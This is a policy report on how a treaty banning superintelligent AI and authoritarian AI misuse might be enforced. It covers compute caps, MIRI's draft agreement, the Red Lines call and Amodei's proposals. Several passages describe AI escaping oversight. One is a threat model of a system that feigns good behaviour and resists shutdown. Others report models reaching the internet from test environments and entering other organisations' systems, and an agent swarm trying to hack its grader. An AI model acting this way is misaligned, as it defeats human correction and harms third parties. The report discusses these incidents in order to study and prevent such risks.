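# Enforcing an international treaty against superintelligent AI and authoritarian misuse of AI

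## What would the treaty prevent, and what does enforcing it involve?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties under which states would agree not to build superintelligent AI, not to use AI for repression or the seizure of power, or both. As of December 2026, no binding treaty of this kind exists. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, including those that bring power, such as science, strategy, persuasion, programming and hacking. Authoritarian misuse means people who hold or seek power using AI to repress a population, seize or entrench rule, or dominate other states. Enforcement means detecting violations, proving them to other states, and responding to them, so that further violations are discouraged.

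The term "super intelligence" can mislead in American official documents written since 29 September 2026, where it covers any AI, including an ordinary chatbot. That day, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line. They start with a huge network of adjustable numbers, have it attempt tasks, and nudge the numbers towards whatever scored well. The resulting system scores well, but its developers can only partly work out why. It may have learned to pursue what they intended, or it may have learned to pursue something that went along with high scores during training but later diverges from what they intended.

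In a weak system, that difference shows up as a fault, and the developers correct it. They may not be able to correct a superintelligent one. A system pursuing almost any goal does better if nobody switches it off or retrains it, and if it has more money and computers. If it can also out-think its operators, it could behave well while they can still correct it and stop behaving well once they can't. Humans would then have lost control, possibly permanently.

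Experts disagree about how likely this is. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that safe development is possible if developers meet these conditions. Supporters of a ban think nobody yet knows how to meet them for a superintelligence, and would forbid building one until somebody does.

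Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. According to Mascellino, OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. These incidents are small in scale and far from a takeover, but they are some evidence against assuming that a system will stay inside a boundary because its developers meant it to.

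### Three kinds of authoritarian misuse

Authoritarian misuse does not require superintelligence, and its three kinds differ enough that a rule against one may do nothing about the others.

A government can use AI to repress its own population by reading private messages, recognising faces in a crowd, ranking people by how suspicious they look, and deleting what they write. Without AI, a secret police needs many informers and clerks for this work, which limits how many people it can watch closely. Existing AI models are good enough to remove much of that limit.

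Seizure or entrenchment of power means that a small group takes over a state or an incumbent makes their own removal impossible. Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers to obey orders and officials to process them, and either may refuse. A ruler who can use AI systems to do that work has less to fear from a refusal. The person responsible could be a president, a general or the head of an AI company, and it could happen in a democracy.

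Domination of other states means coercing them through an advantage in weapons, cyberattack or economic output. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Those wars involve present-day AI. In the extreme case, a government would have a superintelligence that obeys it, while its neighbours would have none. The two dangers meet here because the same project could lead to domination if its builders keep control of the superintelligence, or to a disaster that also harms the builders if they don't.

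### Why the two dangers come as a pair

Amodei calls a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also argues that developers must slow down enough to get through the current period safely. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the competitive argument more bluntly on 20 November, saying that American laboratories have to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

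Two rival governments must each choose whether to race or stop. A government that races will take the lead if its rival stops, while one that stops when its rival races gives up the lead, perhaps to a regime that will use it for domination. Each therefore has a reason to race whatever the other does, and both rush the testing that might have kept the system under control, even though both may well have preferred that neither raced.

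The argument depends on the lead being worth having. A government has no reason to race if it is convinced that a superintelligence would escape whoever built it. An enforceable treaty therefore has to restrain the governments that expect to keep control and see an enormous benefit in being first. The treaty would make each side's restraint conditional on the other's, which works only if each can check that the other is complying.

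Even if every country obeyed a ban on superintelligence, much of the danger from authoritarian misuse of AI would remain. Authoritarian governments would still have today's AI and could keep using it against their own citizens. Negotiators could add a prohibition on repression, but this might drive away the governments whose signatures are most important to the ban on superintelligence.

### Chips, compute and FLOP

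Most proposals aim to control AI through its hardware. Software is easy to copy and people carry ideas with them, but the most capable AI runs on specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. The United States already restricts which of these chips China may buy.

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, can do roughly 10^15 of them a second. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips as a number of H100-equivalents. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days and gets 40% of their theoretical speed, which is fairly typical. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In theory, a developer with 1,000 chips could reach the same total in 1,000 days. A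 cap on total FLOP is therefore a different rule from a cap on the number of chips, and a violator with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by running them for longer.

Compute is used to train AI models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. Answering a question and scanning a photograph are both inference. A large training run ties up thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months, so it is fairly conspicuous. Inference comes in small pieces that an operator can spread over many sites. A government that wants to watch its citizens with a model it already has needs only inference, so a limit on training barely affects its surveillance. A project to build superintelligence almost certainly needs a great deal of training, and most proposed limits apply to training.

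### Three kinds of violator

A state that has joined the treaty may cheat. It has accepted inspectors and declared its data centres, so other states know roughly where to look and have a legal right to do so. But the cheating state knows exactly what the inspectors can see, and it can build the forbidden project somewhere else.

International law does not bind a state to a treaty it never joined, so a non-member could train a superintelligence without breaching the treaty and would not have to accept inspections. Members would have to rely on their intelligence services, their control over what they sell to that state, and whatever pressure they are willing to apply.

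Private actors, such as a company, a criminal network, or a group of enthusiasts with rented chips, could also violate the treaty. Normally, the government of the country where they operate would enforce the treaty against them, as the treaty requires. This fails if that government is weak or secretly helping them. It also fails for authoritarian misuse, because the violator is usually the government itself, which controls the police who would have to make the arrests.

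### The chain of enforcement, and when cheating pays

Enforcement has four parts: detection, judgment, response and deterrence. Someone must detect a suspicious activity, and someone must judge whether it breaks the treaty, since a large data center may be used for something like weather forecasting. States then respond, with anything from a demand for access to sanctions or force. If would-be violators expect all of this to happen, they are deterred, and the first three parts are seldom needed.

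A simple condition, familiar from the economics of crime, describes the last link. Let p be the chance that the violator is caught and stopped, B its gain if it succeeds, and C its loss if it is caught. Counting compliance as zero, violation pays when

(1 − p)B > pC

If the probability of detection p is 0.5, cheating is worthwhile whenever the gain B from going undetected is larger than the loss C from being caught. If p is 0.9, the condition becomes 0.1B > 0.9C, so cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the loss. Good detection can therefore make up for mild penalties.

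But p is the probability that every step of enforcement succeeds, so it can be much lower than the probability of any single step. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing a secret project, states then have an 80% chance of agreeing in time that it is a violation, and their response has a 70% chance of stopping it. Then p is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, even though each step is likely to succeed.

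The potential gain from cheating is a harder problem. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting supremacy may value success at a hundred times the cost of any sanctions. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped and sanctioned exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of the gain. If its leaders come to believe they would lose control of the system, the expected gain shrinks or becomes a loss, and they need very little deterring. If they are reckless or think themselves beyond punishment, the threat of sanctions hardly deters them, and the other states have to physically prevent the project.

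Fear of a rival also makes a government more tempted to cheat. If a government thinks there is a chance q that its rival will secretly succeed, expects to suffer harm D if that happens, and believes its own success would protect it, the condition for cheating becomes (1 − p)(B + qD) > pC. With B = C = 10 and p = 0.6, a government without this fear complies, because the left side is 4 and the right side is 6. A 10% suspicion of a harm worth 100 raises the left side to 8, so the government cheats, even though its gain from supremacy is unchanged. Inspections can help even when they catch nobody, because they can lower q.

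### Stopped in time, or punished late

For superintelligence, p has to be the probability that a violator is caught and stopped before the project succeeds. Even conclusive proof counts toward 1 − p if it comes a week after completion. A government that already commands a superintelligence may be able to withstand sanctions or defeat an attack, in which case C is never imposed. If the builders have lost control, there may be nobody left to punish and no point in punishing anyone.

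Enforcers therefore have to stop a violator within the breakout time, which is the time it needs to complete the forbidden project once it stops complying. Suppose breakout takes six months. If inspectors notice the violation in month two and a council rules on it in month five, but sanctions only begin to hurt after two years, enforcement fails completely even though everyone did their job.

A ruler benefits from repression day by day, so a penalty that arrives late can still take away future benefits, though it can't undo the harm to people already in prison. Investigators also become more likely to succeed over time. If they have a 5% chance each month of exposing a hidden programme, they have about a 26% chance of exposing it within six months and about a 71% chance within two years. For a superintelligence project with a six-month breakout, only the 26% chance matters, because later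 exposure comes too late. With repression, finding states willing to impose C may be harder than detection.

The other two kinds of misuse, coups and domination of other states, are more like superintelligence than repression because they are hard to punish afterward. A coup can be over in days, and the new ruler then controls the courts that would have tried the plotters, though foreign governments can still punish the new regime. Once a state dominates the others, the countries that might have punished it no longer can.

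### What exists in December 2026

Governments and companies have made many AI commitments in the second half of 2026, but none of them bans superintelligence or sets up a way to enforce a ban.

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to build four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino notes that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves, with a vague reference to possible later laws. Amodei reports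 that Anthropic has also voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access like an employee's.

Nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed the Paris Call of 9 November, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign. Developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers also agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reporting would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), and the text makes that hard to dispute. The call names loss of control as a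 risk, but not repression or the seizure of power.

The UN track is at an earlier stage. In Barbados on 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Such methods would be useful to any later treaty, but a Secretary-General can only ask for them, and a framework for managing risk may well allow some AI development that a ban would forbid.

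In July, 29 countries signed the founding treaty of a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The treaty creates an intergovernmental body for cooperation on AI, not a ban.

Any ban on superintelligence would need the United States and China. So far, after a summit in Washington in September, they have agreed only to set up a hotline for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and a dialogue whose stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff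 the hotline or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Either side could use the hotline to warn the other about an accident it chooses to report, but not to find out what the other is hiding.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on keeping the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent reported one substantive agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but he didn't describe how either side could check it. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in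 mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a tariff truce is on the agenda, according to AsiaOne.

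## What treaties have been proposed?

Early proposals relied on capping computing power. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty under which states would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of training compute and create an international agency to enforce the ban. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, called for twenty years without superintelligence, international institutions to hold states to this, and a joint laboratory to do advanced research under tight safeguards.

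The most detailed of three later proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), more than 300 prominent figures ask governments to agree on a list of things nobody may do with AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes slowing AI development in three steps, only the last of which needs an agreement with authoritarian states.

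| | MIRI draft | Red Lines call | Amodei's three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Whatever governments agree on; the examples include uncontrolled self-replication, mass surveillance and social scoring | No fixed list; limits on the speed of progress |
| Whom it binds | States that join, with pressure on the rest | States that join | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then perhaps authoritarian states |
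| Who decides | The United States and China, unanimously | Member states, with an independent body overseeing | Companies and democratic governments, at least to begin with |
| Loss of control | Main target | Partly covered | Main target |
| Repression | Not covered | Covered by the examples | Not covered directly |
| Seizure of power | Covered only where it needs superintelligence | Partly covered, through a line on mass manipulation | Not covered directly |
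| Domination of other states | Covered only where it needs superintelligence | Barely covered | Covered where the dominating state is authoritarian |

### What the MIRI draft forbids

Under the first article, each member state promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone else from building it on its territory. On its own, this promise would be almost impossible to police, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that. So Scher and colleagues add a presumption that anyone who trains an AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then have to measure computation, which is hard, but they don't have to prove what the developer intended.

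The draft has four main limits:

- 10^24 FLOP: no training run may use more than this.
- 10^23 FLOP: nobody may use more than this on post-training, which means further training of a model that already exists. Any model from before the agreement falls under this limit.
- 10^22 FLOP: anyone planning a run above this must report it beforehand and let inspectors monitor it.
- 16 H100-equivalents: any larger cluster of chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

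A run on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, at about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would use 35 times the maximum.

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer gives a technical body the training code, supervised access to the training data, and an estimate of the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then each approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it looks worrying. It can also make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

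Existing models can stay in use, and small training runs need no permission. But the draft restricts research that would reduce the computation needed to train powerful AI, because such research would make a cap on computation less effective over time.

Only members may own large clusters or chip factories. A state can leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first remove its clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb. They don't explain why a government that had decided to race ahead on AI would give up its chips before leaving. If it kept them, their remedy would be sanctions or, ultimately, force.

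### Why the limits are so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their draft agreement instead limits the computation used in training, which developers know roughly in advance. Nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous either, so the draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a little below what developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art, took about three times that much. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit.

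The margin allows for improvements in training methods, which will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute today. It also reduces the risk of setting the limit too high. If MIRI is right about the danger, that would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low, because there may be no chance to correct it. A limit that is too low would deprive the world of some useful AI until the treaty's members raised it.

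The separate limit on post-training is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can try to stop people from improving them much, which is why the post-training limit is ten times lower than the limit for new models.

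The 16-chip limit follows from the other limits. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses fast, low-precision arithmetic, in which an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and gets half of that speed in practice. Sixteen chips then do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore easily do a run that they should have reported, but a forbidden run would be very slow.

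With more chips, the patience needed drops quickly:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

A state that hid 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks. That amount of computation was ordinary in 2025 and didn't produce superintelligence, so exceeding the limit wouldn't mean the state had reached it. The limit is meant as a tripwire, and its designers hope it is well below the dangerous level.

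The limit of sixteen chips is also a compromise between safety and practicality. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals, and nobody would cross it by accident. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. To make it harder to evade the limit by splitting up a cluster, their proposal counts chips in separate buildings as one cluster if a fast enough connection links them or if they work on the same task.

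Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses. More seriously, the guesses assume an early halt. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, and states would have to control inference as well. Scher and colleagues wrote this in November 2025, when they believed their plan would work if governments adopted it at once. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need more intrusive controls than the draft contains.

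### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. The council would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body. The technical body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking their use and reviewing new models, and either government could veto its decisions.

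It seems that each superpower could block a challenge inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the two countries verify compliance independently through their own intelligence services, alongside the technical body. If the United States vetoed an inspection, China could still watch by satellite and draw its own conclusions from the refusal. But suspicion is a weaker basis for action than an inspector's report, especially when the evidence comes from spies and the accuser can't show it to anyone.

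*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's plan on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could send inspectors anywhere, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. This would make enforcement much stronger if both joined, but it also gives them a good reason not to join, since each would be letting other governments decide who visits its most sensitive sites. The later draft gives up some enforcement power to get both countries' signatures, which are essential.

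Unanimity also makes the limits hard to change in either direction. One government can't relax them on its own because of an election or a lobbying campaign, but it can stop the council from tightening them, even if someone discovers a much cheaper way to train AI. The head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it.

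Other states would have little say. They could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. The council's own amendments would take effect for everyone. A university in Brazil would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector for a 10^23 FLOP training run. Scher and colleagues still expect other countries to join, partly because those countries would come to share the fear of superintelligence and partly because of what the two superpowers could offer or withhold. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party. The draft suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan lets international inspectors in without being a member of the treaty.

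The draft would prevent any authoritarian misuse that depends on superintelligence, including the extreme form of domination, but it does nothing about everyday repression. Scher and colleagues argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They accept that a system for tracking chips and researchers could itself be abused, but think the present course is far more dangerous.

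### Six stages, and how far governments have got

Scher and colleagues published the proposal again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, and still found that the political will for it did not exist. MIRI points out that this is often true of policies until it suddenly isn't, and suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support could change things. The original report also describes a gradual route, which its authors present as a hypothetical scenario:

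1. The United States and China jointly renounce certain uses of AI, such as being the first to attack power grids or hospitals with it, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other once a year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
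5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs and on the balance of power.
6. The world builds it, with safeguards.

The incident hotline that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles a small part of stage two. Most of stage one is still missing, including any joint promise about cyberattacks. The last two stages mean that the plan is not a permanent ban, but Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as the problem takes to solve, potentially decades. Any government that signs would have to believe that its rival will wait just as long.

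### The Red Lines call

The Red Lines campaign calls for prohibitions that even governments hostile to each other could accept, because they share an interest in avoiding disaster. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its supporters come from both sides of the US-China rivalry and include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

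The campaign's website divides possible red lines into limits on what AI systems can do and limits on how people may use them. The first group includes bans on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and on systems that humans couldn't immediately shut down after losing control. The second includes bans on mass surveillance and social scoring, which means rating citizens on their behaviour and treating them accordingly. Few other proposals deal with both loss of control and repression. However, the campaign gives these red lines only as examples. It doesn't endorse any particular one, and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats.

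A government that authorised its own laboratory to build a self-improving AI would not cross the line on self-replication, because a human would have given permission. The line on shutdown comes closer to a ban on superintelligence, but someone would have to show, before the system existed, that its off switch would fail. Both lines describe the danger more directly than a cap of 10^24 FLOP does, but they are much harder to check.

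The lines on surveillance have a different difficulty, which is that governments are willing to endorse such a principle but may not accept its enforcement. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for a ban on AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. China is a UNESCO member, and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, cites reports that its government has since built AI into its surveillance network and given local police "predictive policing" tools.

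The campaign's own discussions also moved away from repression. It held six workshops in five countries with government representatives, civil society groups and researchers from AI companies, and the same six topics came up every time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and the safety of children. Mass surveillance and social scoring were not among them. Human rights organisations see more agreement. One of them, Global Partners Digital (2026), wrote in July that international bodies and civil society already broadly agree on the need for red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. Both accounts could be true, because most of the bodies that agree do not run police forces.

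The campaign suggests enforcement through a binding treaty, national regulators that license and audit AI systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that checks compliance. This division of labour is sensible for dealing with a company that builds a dangerous model, but less so for government surveillance, where a national regulator would have to penalise the government that appointed it.

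### What happened to the 2026 deadline

The signatories asked for an agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but the organisers' plan for the year was more modest. They hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would produce a clear list. The plan was then for either the General Assembly to consider a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states to open treaty talks by December.

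Little of this has happened. The campaign held a workshop during the Indian summit, but reports no endorsement by governments there. In Geneva, Guterres made red lines one of his four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* describes the summary of that event as focusing on subjects such as unequal access to AI, human rights and international cooperation. Delegations from 163 countries attended, but they didn't agree on a list of red lines. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

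The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to a statement by willing states, but its promises are voluntary and it doesn't start treaty negotiations.

With less than four weeks of the year left, governments have almost certainly missed the deadline, and the UN's plans now extend well past it. The one-year period Guterres proposed in November lasts until late 2027, and the next session of the Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

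### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wants companies to spend longer making each new model safe, but he doesn't want to ban them from training new ones. He thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The speed-up in AI research helped persuade him, as did an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

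In the first step, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety promises and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. A later treaty could rely on such evaluators to see what happens inside a laboratory, which satellites can't show. Anthropic has committed to this step, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other leading companies.

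In the second step, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need their governments' help because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Amodei's November essay sketches American legislation that includes audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and verifiable. The essay describes this as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The steps need not happen strictly in order.

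In passages that Shultz quotes, Amodei argues that in the second step, American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects will pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If the gap is still about that size, democracies can't get Amodei's year or two unless they widen their lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

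Amodei tries to do both. To protect the lead, he would ban sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, tighten security at AI companies, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. But the better this works, the less attractive the third step becomes to China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the US threaten to restrict trade to get both countries to slow down. The US could then bargain with the restrictions, whereas in Amodei's plan they stay in force whatever China agrees to, which gives China less reason to agree to anything.

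### Does the coalition leave out the states it most needs?

In June 2026, before the three-step plan appeared, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and restrict its adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objected that such a group couldn't verify what happened in countries outside it, where some of the danger would be, and would have little legitimacy with governments that had no part in writing the rules. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were meant for rivals as well as friends.

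Amodei's third step partly answers this, since it seeks an agreement with the excluded governments. Until that agreement exists, the point about verification still stands, because evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't find out anything about a laboratory in Shenzhen. Ryan admits that inspections are difficult even with wide membership, and notes that the United States abandoned a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 after a decade of work. Ryan sees that as a reason to start designing inspections early. The complaint about legitimacy also applies to MIRI's draft, which includes China but gives most of the world no vote.

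Shultz thinks Amodei's attitude to China is an obstacle. Amodei claims that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing", and Shultz finds no evidence for either part of this claim. Shultz adds that, in a television interview, Amodei would say only that the US and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI for making biological weapons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries instead that the head of the company currently in the lead, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, is proposing how fast everyone should develop AI.

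Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether there is a race of the kind Amodei describes. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a Chinese lead would consist of. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had AI in more of its factories and vehicles. A company might be ahead in September and behind in October. To dominate others with drones, a state also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide.

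This argument is persuasive for leads of a few months between models like today's, but less so if AI takes over AI research. A small head start could then quickly grow into a large one, and a sufficiently capable AI could help with the factories and energy too. Bauschard has a second argument for that case. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet when discussing China he assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it. If a system is powerful enough to make all other sources of national strength irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

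The race could also cause the war each side hopes to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if they thought their rivals were about to gain a lasting advantage. A slowdown that preserves the American lead would not remove that fear. MIRI's draft would hold both countries to the same limits from the start, but the United States would have to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback.

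## Can the world's AI chips be counted?

A treaty that limits compute has to start with a count of chips, because inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until they know it exists. The MIRI draft's limit of sixteen unmonitored chips, for example, would achieve little unless somebody knew where the rest were.

Chips are far easier to count than code or ideas. Inspectors could also count the data centres that house them, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred to track the chips. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a violator may not need a conspicuous building. The violator would still need chips, and nearly all of them come from a handful of factories.

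### Few designers and fewer factories

A finished AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI processors probably come from two or three of its plants. Two or three companies make most of the memory. The most advanced plants depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

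Design is less concentrated than manufacture. Nvidia supplied only about 65% of the computing power that five large designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, although Scher and colleagues wrote that year that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Google came second. Its supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to *AI chips*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. One company's orders are therefore no longer enough for a count, but inspectors at the factories could still see most of what the designers order. They could tell AI chips from phone chips made in the same plant by the AI chips' large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices.

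### How a register would work

The MIRI draft would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction:

1. **Production.** Inspectors monitor the plants that make the memory and the processors, and those that package, test and assemble them. A plant that they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. The council can also cap yearly output, so that no state builds up a reserve.
2. **Identity.** Each member submits a register of its clusters, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where they have them, and how they connect to each other. The first register is due within 120 days, and updates at least every 90 days after that.
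3. **Transfer.** An owner who wants to move or sell chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. The technical body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders.
4. **Placement.** Every cluster above the limit goes into a declared facility, perhaps one that inspectors can reach within twelve hours of landing at an international airport. Owners keep their chips, but a small company may have to house them in somebody else's data centre and use them remotely.
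5. **Destruction.** A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that somebody has destroyed it. Otherwise, an owner could write off a thousand chips, repair them and put them to use elsewhere.

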